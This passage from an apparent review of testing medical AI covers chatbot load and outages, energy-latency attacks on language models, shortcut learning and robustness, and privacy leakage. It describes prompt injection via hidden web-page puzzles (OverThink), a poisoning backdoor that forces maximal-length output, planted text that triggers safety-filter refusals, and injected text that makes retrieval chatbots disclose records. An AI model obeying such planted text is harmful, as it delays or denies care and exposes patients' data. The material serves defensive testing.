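Wu and colleagues tested their system with up to 32 simultaneous users, for five minutes at each level. At the highest level, it completed 66.4 transactions a minute with no failures. The median transaction took between 23.6 and 27.6 seconds across all levels. They also compressed a day's pattern of 275 patient arrivals into 12 minutes and added extra arrivals at shift changes, which is a good way to create a realistic spike. The system never reached saturation, so the test doesn't show at what load it would fail. They caution that results from one workstation do not predict performance under sustained use in a hospital.

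*AIDCare*, a diabetes app with a medical language model, is closer to a patient chatbot. Its developers sent 500 queries one after another, so they measured response speed rather than performance under load. Replies took 1.74 seconds on average, and 95% arrived within 1.98 seconds. If the server could handle only one query at a time, it would saturate at about 34 queries a minute. The cervical-screening chatbot was timed on only 11 replies, and its developers left scaling to the companies that host the application and the model.

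Most evidence on outages concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that many people use for health questions. In October 2026, IBTimes Australia reported that one monitoring service had counted 45 OpenAI incidents in 90 days. One was major, and the median incident lasted just under two hours. Another service counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November, including minor faults in single features. Neither count measures how often a typical patient would have been unable to get an answer.

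User complaints are an even less reliable measure of availability. On December 1, a fault affected OpenAI's usage dashboards but not its models, yet over 80% of problem reports on the website Downdetector at the time concerned ChatGPT. A hospital would learn more by sending its own chatbot a test question every minute and recording the result.

The most serious recent outage was on September 3, when ChatGPT stopped working for many users worldwide. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which a load test might not have revealed. Claude and Grok had problems around the same time, and UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) also refers to a simultaneous outage of all three. A hospital that plans to switch to another company's model in an emergency should therefore also have a fallback that uses no language model.

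Such an outage could affect many vulnerable people. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its 900 million users, or 1.35 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such conversation a week, spread evenly over time, a two-hour outage affecting everyone would coincide with about 16,000 of these conversations. Not all of these people would necessarily come to harm, since some would find help elsewhere, and the article also describes chatbots whose safeguards failed. Still, the estimate gives hospitals a good reason to test the fallback as carefully as the chatbot.

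## Inputs that make a model slow or expensive

An energy-latency attack can overload a service without the extra requests of a flood, because each hostile request takes far more work to process. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a request can be short and look harmless, so limits on request rates and message sizes often let it through. The model's answer may also be correct.

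Take the 32-slot chatbot from the previous section, with 2 requests a second and an average reply time of 10 seconds. Now suppose that one request in ten is hostile and takes 100 seconds, while the total stays at 2 a second. The average time rises to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 seconds,

and by Little's law the service needs 2 × 19 = 38 slots. With only 32, it completes about 101 requests a minute while 120 arrive, so the backlog grows by about 19 a minute. After ten minutes, a new patient would wait nearly two minutes for a reply to start.

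The attacker in this example sends only 12 requests a minute. A limit of six requests a minute per account stopped a simple flood from one account, but this attacker could stay within it by using two accounts. The service would saturate even if only one request in 15 were hostile.

### From sponge examples to long answers

Shumailov and colleagues introduced these inputs in 2021, calling them sponge examples. According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often increased language models' energy use and delay about 30-fold, and they raised one cloud translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. They work in two ways. Some hardware saves energy by skipping calculations that involve a zero, and a sponge example leaves fewer zeros to skip. It can also make the model process or generate more tokens, which caused most of the added energy use and delay in language models.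 The effect on image classifiers was smaller. A later study could not reproduce the original results and found that energy use rose by about 3% at most.

Many image and ECG classifiers do nearly the same calculations for every input, so an attacker can do little to increase their computation. But a language model generates tokens until it produces an end marker, so its computation depends on the input. In one set of experiments on translation models, changing a single character or token increased the delay by between 85% and 3,153%. Most public translation models allowed far longer outputs than a typical translation needs, with 1,370 of 1,455 allowing 500 to 600 tokens.

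Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an attacker even more room to lengthen the output. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this output can become too long. In overthinking, the model stays on the question and eventually stops, but takes many more steps than it needs. In unbounded drift, it loses track of the task or can't stop normally, and may repeat itself. Software that looks for repeated text is more likely to catch drift than overthinking.

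An attacker can slow down a chatbot that someone else is using. In an attack called OverThink, the attacker hides an unrelated puzzle in a public web page. A model that reads the page still answers the user's question correctly, but with up to 46 times the normal amount of reasoning. This could delay answers to a patient whose chatbot searches the web. Attackers can also plant a backdoor that makes the model write until it reaches a limit. In one study, the backdoor worked every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and it survived later safety training.

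### Searching with and without the parameters

A white-box tester can calculate how likely the model is to produce the token that ends its reply. If that chance were 1 in 300 at every token, the average reply would be 300 tokens long, and lowering the chance to 1 in 3,000 would lengthen the average to 3,000 tokens. The tester uses gradients to find a prompt that lowers this chance. One such method, Engorgio, made outputs 2 to 13 times longer and took less than three minutes to prepare a prompt for one model.

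This method becomes less reliable as the reply gets longer. Models choose each token partly at random, so a long reply can depart from what the tester planned. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by targeting the start of the reply. It searches for added text that makes a reasoning model open by expressing doubt, after which the model tends to keep rechecking its work. The search also favours text that keeps the model's later steps focused on that opening and its choice of each token uncertain.

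The attack lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer to a set of school maths problems from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5. Two larger models gave answers 3.3 and 7.8 times as long as usual. The smallest model's accuracy also fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because many replies reached the 16,384-token limit before they gave a final answer. A tester should therefore record accuracy as well as delay.

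Black-box testers can't see the chance that a model will end its reply, but they can count the tokens in each reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, used only this count to guide their search for prompts that produce long replies. A 100-token prompt can correspond to more than 400,000 numbers inside a large model, which is far too many to adjust by trial and error, so they controlled a short prompt with 20 numbers instead. Their program tried a batch of settings for those numbers, converted each setting into a prompt, measured the length of the replies, and moved towards the settings that produced the longest ones.

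In tests on eight models, including commercial ones, researchers found prompts that produced replies of about 4,000 tokens, the most the tests allowed. The search cost about $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts made for one model rarely worked on unrelated models, which mostly gave replies of fewer than 800 tokens, but they worked much better between models fine-tuned on the same data. So even if another model resists a set of prompts, a hospital can't assume that its own chatbot is safe. The chatbot is more likely to be vulnerable if it shares fine-tuning data with a model that failed.

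### What happens to other users

A long reply costs the provider money, but it harms other patients only if it slows the model's replies to them. To measure this delay, Miao and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor and sent it 20 requests a minute. When 10% of the requests were hostile, the time to first token doubled or tripled, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens a second to less than 60.

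Patients might not notice either change. In a separate run with a black-box version of the attack, the time to first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds. If the generation speeds are per reply, a 300-token answer would take 5 seconds instead of about 4. The rise in the average number of replies in progress, from 2 to 17, is more worrying. This server could handle the load because only 17% of its key-value cache was in use, but a busier one might not.

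Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that attacks which only lengthen replies are largely ineffective against modern servers, because under continuous batching the long requests mostly delay themselves. In their first experiment, 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, but other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%.

That protection depends on the server having free slots and memory. The 32-slot chatbot runs out of slots, so continuous batching would not protect it. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, one attack that only lengthens replies still increased the average time to first token from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds on one model and from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds on another. Engorgio had almost no effect on any of the three models tested. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that long replies do little harm to other users until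 the server is nearly full.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the scheduler, the software that decides which requests run and when. Their attack first fills the shared cache with long replies, so new requests must wait. It then adds smaller requests to keep the cache full, which forces the scheduler to keep interrupting replies and repeating work. The average time to first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds on one model and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on another. On the third model, this version of the attack did less damage than the best attack that only lengthened replies.

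The server used default settings, with no limit on how much of the cache one customer could occupy. Spreading the model across eight graphics processors gave it enough memory to withstand the attack, but a hospital may not have the spare hardware to do this. The attack also took less effort at busy times, when ordinary users had already filled part of the cache.

Li and colleagues report much worse damage, with ten or fewer hostile prompts a minute cutting a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. But one of their test servers, which had four older consumer graphics cards, slowed markedly even when they limited every reply to 256 tokens. Ten such replies a minute amount to at most 43 tokens a second, whereas the Japanese hospital system in the previous section generated 908. A server that can't keep up with 43 tokens a second would also struggle with ten ordinary patients a minute.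 Li and colleagues also overloaded a larger model on eight specialised processors, but that server handled requests first in, first out, so long replies may have delayed short ones more than they would under continuous batching.

### When extra work becomes a failure

A model can become many times slower without the whole service failing. Gu and colleagues describe a simple way to calculate the difference. Let *T* be the normal time for the whole task, *f* the share of that time spent on the part under attack, and *A* the number of times longer that part takes. The whole task then takes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long, and it misses a deadline *D* only if

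*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

Suppose a triage chatbot normally answers in 10 seconds, 9 of which are spent running the model, and a patient needs an answer within 30 seconds. An attack succeeds if it slows the model by a factor of more than 3.2. Several of the attacks above exceed that, so a chatbot that reads a tampered web page could answer the patient too late, even if the server is otherwise idle.

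A bedside monitor may have much more time to spare. If it normally analyses a heartbeat in 0.2 seconds, spends half of that time running the model, and must raise an alarm within 2 seconds, an attacker has to make the model take 19 times as long to delay the alarm past that limit. Changing the signal can't slow a classifier that much if it does the same calculations for every heartbeat. The monitor would be more vulnerable if it ran on a battery, because extra energy use could matter even if every alarm arrived on time.

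Altered inputs can delay results for other users who share the same server. Some systems run a small model on the device and send uncertain cases to a larger one on a shared server. In an experiment with images, slight alterations increased the share of cases sent to the larger model from 46.3% to 99.9%. This doubled demand on a server that was already near capacity, and the 99th percentile delay for other users rose about tenfold. If a ward's monitors worked this way, an attacker who could alter signals from many of them could delay alarms for other patients.

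The harm also depends on what the system does when the model is late. A monitor that waits silently might miss a cardiac arrest, while one that switches to simple heart-rate limits would still sound an alarm, though perhaps with more false alarms. None of the studies cited in this section tested a clinical system, so the chatbot and monitor figures are only illustrations. Some of the best evidence of physical harm comes from simulated driving. One attack made a car's object-tracking software 454 times slower and its whole camera system 28 times slower. The car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

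### Inputs that trigger refusals

An attacker can also deny service by making the model refuse to help. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that played a robot short phrases suggesting danger, which made it stop moving in up to 98.3% of cases. They also warn that attackers could exploit software that declines to answer when it can't verify a result. They distinguish these attacks from latency attacks because the model does no extra work.

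The same could plausibly happen to a health chatbot. Text hidden in a patient's document might resemble a request for dangerous information and cause a safety filter to reject a harmless question about a medicine. This risk is extrapolated from the results for robots, not measured. A load test would not reveal the problem and might show faster responses, because refusals are short. Testers can look for it by asking the same harmless questions with and without the planted text and comparing the refusal rates.

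Attackers can also slow the safety filter if it uses a reasoning model. In one study, hostile text made such filters generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and a single tampered document could delay other programs that shared the filter. Testers should therefore time the filter separately from the chatbot.

### Limits on work and their cost to patients

The most direct defence is a hard limit on how much work each request can cause. If the 32-slot chatbot stopped every reply at 1,000 tokens, a hostile request would last about 30 seconds instead of 100. The average request time would fall to about 12 seconds, and the service would need only 24 of its 32 slots, so it would no longer saturate. The attacker would have to send about 30% of all requests to overload it.

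A hard limit works even if the attack isn't detected. Detection can be difficult. In one study, hostile prompts got past three kinds of detector more than 98% of the time. An instruction to answer briefly isn't a hard limit, because the model may still give a long answer.

The limit has to cover the whole request, including hidden reasoning, searches and calls to other software. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that led models through long chains of tool calls, using more than 60,000 tokens in total while still completing the user's task. A limit on each reply might not stop such an attack.

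Miao and colleagues tested several defences against the black-box version of their attack. The table shows the average number of replies in progress and the time to first token.

| Condition | Replies in progress | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22 ms |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40 ms |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens per reply | 6.2 | 30 ms |
| Limits on each user's requests and tokens | 16.4 | 43 ms |
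| Blocking the attacker's internet address | 7.4 | 37 ms |
| Blocking, but the attacker changes address | 19.3 | 44 ms |
| Stopping suspicious replies early | 26.0 | 68 ms |

The last row is surprising. Miao and colleagues suggest that further hostile requests took up the capacity this defence freed. But by Little's law, if requests arrive at the same rate, stopping replies early should leave fewer in progress at any time. Variation between runs or a fault in the setup may be a better explanation, so this result isn't a good reason to reject the defence.

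Hard limits also affect patients who need long answers. If ordinary replies had a 1 in 300 chance of ending at each token, a 1,000-token limit would cut off about 3.5% of them. The shortened replies would probably go disproportionately to people with complicated questions, such as someone who takes eight medicines and asks which ones interact. A reasoning model might reach the limit before giving any answer. On the weaker server that Li and colleagues tested, only a limit of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, fully prevented the slowdown, and that is too short for much health advice.

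Li and colleagues had more success with a scheduler that gives each request 1,024 tokens at a time and then sends it to the back of the queue. This protected the service from a single attacker without imposing such a short limit on replies. However, it repeatedly interrupted long legitimate answers, and several attackers working together could still fill the queue.

Another option is to limit the total work that unknown users can cause. In the experiment with images, this reduced the 99th percentile delay for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds when the attacker used many identities. But the system then refused to pass 52.1% of legitimate requests from unknown users to the larger model, up from 2.8%. At a hospital, unknown users could include new patients who haven't registered yet.

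Hospitals can reduce the harm from a limit by having the chatbot put urgent advice first and letting patients ask it to continue. They should also test every limit on long, legitimate questions when no attack is under way, and report how many answers each limit cuts off or blocks.

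## What the tests say about performance on new patients

The tests described so far measure how well a model works when someone is trying to make it fail. A hospital also needs to know how well the model will work on its own patients when nobody interferes. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh recommend black-box and white-box tests for both purposes. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, although using the same tests for both is appealing because attacking a model costs much less than collecting and labelling scans from several hospitals.

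### Three properties that can come apart

- **Same-source performance** is how well a model does on new cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data. A held-out test measures this.
- **Performance under natural change** is how well it does at another hospital, on another scanner or with a different population. External validation measures this by running the finished model, unchanged, on cases from elsewhere.
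- **Performance under deliberate change** is how well it does when someone alters the input to cause an error. Attack tests measure this.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues measured all three in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022). They trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth. One network was trained in the ordinary way, one was trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and one was trained with TRADES, a method that penalises the network when an attack changes its output. The attacks could change each pixel's value by up to 2/255. The table gives each network's accuracy.

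| Training | Original hospitals, no attack | New hospital, no attack | Original hospitals, attacked | New hospital, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The ordinary network was the most accurate of the three at the new hospital, but it was almost always wrong under attack. External validation alone would have made it look like the best.

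Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on data from new places. In another of their experiments, on photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, an adversarially trained network was 52.9% accurate under attack at the original locations. At new locations, with no attack, its accuracy was only 27.5%, compared with 44.1% for an ordinary network.

A model that always answers "healthy" is perfectly robust, because no change to the input can alter its answer. Its accuracy is simply the share of patients who are healthy. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. The always-healthy model would be 98.8% accurate on the NIH images and 65.8% accurate on the Mount Sinai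 ones, with an AUC of 50% on both.

### Why attacks might predict performance elsewhere

The argument for using attacks to judge generalisability is that a model may rely on image features unrelated to the disease. An attack exposes this by changing those features while leaving the visible anatomy alone. By this reasoning, a model that fails under attack will also fail on new patients elsewhere, because such features vary between hospitals. A model that withstands the attack must be relying on the disease itself, so it should perform better at other hospitals.

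In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) provide early evidence on using attacks to compare medical models. They trained three networks to classify skin lesions and attacked each with altered images, most of them generated using the other networks. Two of the networks, Inception V4 and MobileNet, classified 81.0% and 80.0% of clean images correctly, but only 63.3% and 56.4% of the attacked ones. The researchers reasonably conclude that accuracy on clean images was not enough to choose between them.

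But their "generalizability" was measured on images from the same library of 1,300 pictures as the training images, so the experiment can't show which network would do better at another clinic. The size of the drop in accuracy under attack can also mislead. A third network, Inception V3, had the smallest drop, from 71.0% to 64.1%, mainly because its accuracy without an attack was ten points lower than Inception V4's. Under attack, the two did about equally well.

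They ran a similar comparison on networks that outline brain structures in MRI scans, adding random noise as a simple kind of natural change. With noise, SegNet's Dice score fell to 0.595, well below U-Net's 0.759. Under attack, SegNet scored slightly higher than U-Net, at 0.470 compared with 0.453. These differences may be unreliable because holding out a fifth of the 27 scans leaves only five or six for testing. Still, noise and attacks ranked the two networks differently, so a tester can't assume that one test can replace the other.

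### What an attack exposes, and what it misses

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested directly whether attacks work by changing features that predict disease but mean nothing to a doctor. They slightly altered training images that a network had classified correctly, so that it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer for each one, and then relabelled each image with that answer. To a specialist, the new collection would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. The only useful link between image and label was the faint pattern the attack had added.

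A second network trained on this collection was tested on unaltered images with their true labels. It scored 59.2% on a tissue task, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on a pneumonia task, where guessing would give 50%. (These scores average the accuracy for each category, so common categories don't dominate.) The network should have learned nothing if the patterns were meaningless, so they must carry information about the diagnosis, at least for images from the same source. This is good support for the claim that attacks exploit features no doctor would use.

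An attack with a small budget can miss a model's reliance on larger features that are just as irrelevant. In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies a disease in the training data instead of on the disease itself. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network that detects collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on those that didn't. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the network did better on patients whose doctors already knew about the problem.

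An attack that shifts each pixel by one or two brightness steps can't hide a chest drain, which appears as a bright tube across the image. A network that uses drains as a shortcut could therefore pass the attack test. If it fails, the altered image looks the same as the original, so the tester doesn't learn whether the drain contributed to the failure.

A more informative test changes only the suspected shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this for networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Radiographers place a small letter on each X-ray to mark left or right, and the style of the letter differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, each prediction shifted toward the class its new letter came from. Swapping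 random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also made a COVID-19 prediction more likely, even though the patient's position is not a sign of the disease.

### Shortcuts at another hospital

Zech and colleagues show that a model can score higher on held-out images by recognising which hospital they came from. Their pneumonia network, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. Most of the difference probably came from the network recognising the hospital. A separate network identified the source of over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the pneumonia network's AUCs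 were 0.805 and 0.733.

To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed, by design, only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. The network did better on new patients from those hospitals when the rate was 9% at one and 1% at the other than when both rates were 5%. The improvement did not carry over to patients from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network learned a shortcut from the difference in rates.

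A held-out test can't reveal such a problem when the test images contain the same shortcut, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes. External validation can miss it too. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks lost half their predictive performance on images from a different source. Some of the remaining performance may still have come from shortcuts, because networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the new images. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both sources, a network could use sex to help predict the disease in both. Irrelevant features often stop working elsewhere, but a hospital can't rely on this to expose every shortcut.

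Performance can also change within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024) trained a COVID-19 model on X-rays taken at one institution up to February 2021. With no attack on the images, its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients from that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran until January 2022.

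### Do hardened models travel better?

A model that is more robust to attacks does not necessarily perform better on patients from a new hospital. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer on kidney cancer slides, training both on a public collection and testing them on 249 patients in Aachen. On unaltered slides the two performed almost equally, with AUCs of 0.960 for the convolutional network and 0.958 for the transformer. Under the strongest of three faint PGD attacks, the AUCs fell to 0.429 and 0.827.

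Adversarial training gives a more direct test because it hardens the same kind of model. The table compares results without an attack at hospitals that supplied no training data.

| Task | Network | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection (Alhamoud and colleagues) | Convolutional | Accuracy | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Kidney cancer type (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues) | Convolutional | AUC | 0.960 | 0.954 |
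| Kidney cancer type (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues) | Transformer | AUC | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| Stomach cancer type (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues) | Convolutional | AUC | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| Stomach cancer type (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues) | Transformer | AUC | 0.768 | 0.737 |

The hardened network did slightly worse every time. Chance could explain most of the differences individually, and some patients appear in more than one row, so these results don't prove that adversarial training does harm. But they don't show the improvement we would expect if the argument were right. In the tumour experiment, performance fell by 3.9 points from the original hospitals to the new one with both ordinary and adversarial training, so hardening didn't narrow the gap either.

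*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results on 22,433 chest X-rays from an outside source. The best hardened network matched the ordinary one overall but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. It used separate normalisation settings for clean and attacked images, which avoided much of the usual loss of accuracy.

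Six radiologists also rated maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary network and 2.69 for the hardened one. The hardened network therefore seemed to rely on more relevant parts of the image, yet it performed no better on new patients. This may be because adversarial training smooths the gradients used to make the maps, which could make them clearer without improving the diagnosis.

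Hardening does help with some kinds of change. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images with blur, noise, altered contrast or compression. Adversarial training raised the score from 24.9% to 45.8% on the tissue task and from 27.7% to 60.9% on retinal scans. On clean images, it lowered the tissue score from 88.6% to 76.1% and the retinal score from 82.9% to 72.6%. Hardening gave the best results on degraded images in four of the five tasks, the exception being pneumonia. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images, which might have achieved the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. They acknowledge that they didn't test images from other hospitals.

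Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, report that combining adversarial training with varied training images improved "generalization performance" on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. They tested this by changing the contrast of images from the same collections. By their description, training with their method also included contrast changes, while plain adversarial training did not. Images from a new hospital differ in ways the model wasn't trained on, so this result is weaker evidence than the word "generalization" suggests.

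In theory, hardening can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. Suppose an X-ray model uses two measurements, the cloudiness of the lung and the brightness of a marker. Cloudiness averages +1 in patients with pneumonia and −1 in everyone else. The marker averages +3 and −3, but in 5% of patients the signs are reversed. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 1 can erase the average difference in cloudiness, but can only shrink the marker's difference from 6 to 4 in the other 95%. A model trained against this attack learns to rely on the marker, and will do badly at a hospital that uses markers differently.

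*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that training on altered data can increase a model's reliance on a misleading feature if that feature is easier to detect than the real sign. It can reduce that reliance if the misleading feature is only moderately linked to the diagnosis, or if the real sign is easier to detect. The experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show which case is more common in medicine. A chest drain is easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung, so training on altered data may make a model rely more on the drain.

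### Poisoned data measures something else

Chen and Esmaeilzadeh suggest that testers could use poisoned data to check a model's generalisability. Let *A*(*D*, *P*) be the accuracy of a model trained on data *D* and tested on patients *P*. External validation keeps the model and changes the patients:

*A*(*D*, *P*) − *A*(*D*, *P*′).

A poisoning test keeps the patients and changes the training data:

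*A*(*D*, *P*) − *A*(*D*′, *P*).

The second difference is the model's sensitivity to its training data, which can be zero even in a model that would fail at every hospital. The support vector machine that probably predicted survival for every patient was stable in this way, but that stability would not help at a new hospital.

If replacing any one training record hardly changes a model's predictions, the model can't have memorised individual patients, and its accuracy on the training data should be close to its accuracy on new cases from the same source. This stability doesn't ensure accuracy on cases from other sources. Zech and colleagues' network could have been completely stable in this sense and still have recognised the hospital instead of the pneumonia, because it learned the same shortcut from thousands of training images.

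Researchers can measure a model's sensitivity to its training data without poisoning any data. Shenouda and colleagues divided their first set of X-rays into training and test patients in 200 different ways and retrained the model each time. This shows how much a reported AUC depends on which patients happen to be in each group, which is useful to know before comparing two models that differ by a few points.

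### Rewording a medical question

For chatbots, natural change includes the way people write. Two patients with the same problem will describe it differently, and one may mention a holiday or misspell a medicine. Testers take questions with agreed answers and write new versions that a clinician would answer the same way. They can reword the question, reorder the answer options or add an irrelevant detail. They should also ask the original question several times, because many chatbots give varying answers to identical wording.

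The change in overall accuracy can hide most of the effect. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 78 after the questions are reworded. If it lost 12 correct answers and gained 10, 15% of its original correct answers depended on the wording, although accuracy fell by only two points. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their test with a mixture of true and false statements.

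The order of the text can have a large effect. The models that Omar and colleagues tested were far more likely to rely on a tampered guideline when it came first. A fair test of ordinary use would average the results over both orders.

The main difference between testing for attackers and testing for new patients is that an attack test counts the worst result among the variations tried. Suppose each of five rewordings independently had a 10% chance of making a chatbot wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. A patient who happened to use one of them would get a wrong answer 10% of the time, while an attacker who could try all five would get at least one wrong answer 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. Pan and colleagues' automated attacker searched for the worst wording, so its 94% success rate is not an estimate of how often real patients would get a wrong answer because they worded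 a question differently.

### Building tests from clinical scenarios

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of data and adapt to many tasks. They would choose test cases for their clinical importance instead of limiting the size of changes to the input. Choosing them this way suits text especially well, because the size of a change to text is a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. They suggest prioritizing misspellings and distracting medical details in text, and common scanner faults in images.

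A developer would write these priorities into a specification for each use of the model. Xian and colleagues give two examples. The first, for a pharmacy chatbot, covers conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, drug interactions, dosage limits, typing errors and questions about drugs that don't exist. It also requires the chatbot to refuse requests for prescription drugs. The second, for a program that writes MRI reports, covers scanners from the four leading manufacturers, common image faults, the major organs and comparisons of up to five images.

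The lists still need numerical thresholds before a program can pass or fail. For the scanner requirement, a tester could collect 100 scans with a confirmed abnormality from each manufacturer's scanners and require the program to detect at least 85% of the abnormal scans from each manufacturer. If the program's true detection rate were 90%, the margin of error for one manufacturer would be about six percentage points either way, so the tester would need more scans to detect small differences between scanners.

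Xian and colleagues argue that it is efficient and sufficient to focus on problems that people commonly expect in use. That is sensible for natural change, but an attacker has good reason to choose an uncommon problem. Xian and colleagues accept that testers can combine scenarios with attacks that have a fixed limit, and a hospital worried about sabotage would need both. The approach also depends on someone thinking of the right scenario, and a team that had never noticed the style of the letters on its X-rays would not have thought to test it.

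Current practice falls well short of this proposal. Xian and colleagues examined over 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, reported for 33.3% of models, but those datasets may come from the same hospitals or allow the same shortcuts. Results from external sites were available for 9.8% of models, from deliberately shifted data for 5.9% and from synthetic data for 3.9%. These percentages fit a total of 51 models, so developers would have tested five at external sites.

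### Which tests belong alongside external validation

None of these tests can replace a trial of the finished model on patients from somewhere else, because only real patients will differ in ways that nobody thought to simulate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), lists independent external validation and prospective validation, which follows new patients as they arrive, among the requirements for clinical use. External validation remains rare. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 516 studies of AI for medical images, fewer than 6% of which included it.

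An external validation set can also be too small to measure performance precisely. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Halving that interval would take roughly four times as many cases, or about 15,000 X-rays at the same rate of pneumonia. A hospital could reach the same precision with fewer X-rays by deliberately including more patients with pneumonia.

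Tests that alter a suspected shortcut are the most useful addition, because they can find a shortcut that works at both hospitals and that external validation would miss. They can also guide a repair. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add diseases to real chest X-rays while preserving the rest of the patient's anatomy. Training on these edited images improved the AUC in external tests by 1% to 11% for five of six conditions, a gain that none of the adversarially trained networks in the table above achieved. Scoring the model separately on patients with and without a chest drain requires no new images, only a record of who had a drain.

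Tests with blurred images and reworded questions can reveal particular problems before a model reaches a hospital, but passing them is little evidence of how the model handles changes they left out. Gradient attacks and poisoned data test security, and a hospital shouldn't accept the results of either as evidence of accuracy on its patients. It should still ask for the attacks to be repeated on its own images. With adversarial training, Alhamoud and colleagues' tumour network was 83.3% accurate under attack at the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but only 61.0% accurate at a new hospital.

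## What the tests say about data breaches

Patand clinical data can be exposed through a breach or through leakage. In a breach, someone gets into the systems around the model and takes stored data, such as patient records or chat logs. In leakage, someone works out facts about the data from the model's answers alone. Better passwords can help prevent breaches and retraining the model can help reduce leakage, but neither defense addresses the other problem.

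Chatbots that look up documents make the distinction less clear. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that search a collection of documents and pass the relevant parts to the model before it answers. The model can repeat a patient's record from that collection even if the record was never in its training data, so a supplier's promise that it didn't train on patient data covers only part of the risk. Injected text can make the chatbot disclose what it has retrieved. An attacker who obtains the numerical codes used for searching may also be able to turn them back into text.

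### Four ways to learn from a model

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | The record and the model's answers, preferably with confidence scores |
| Model inversion | What a typical member of a category looks like | For the strongest image attacks, the parameters and similar images from elsewhere |
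| Extraction of training text | Passages from the training data | Queries, and ideally the opening of the passage |
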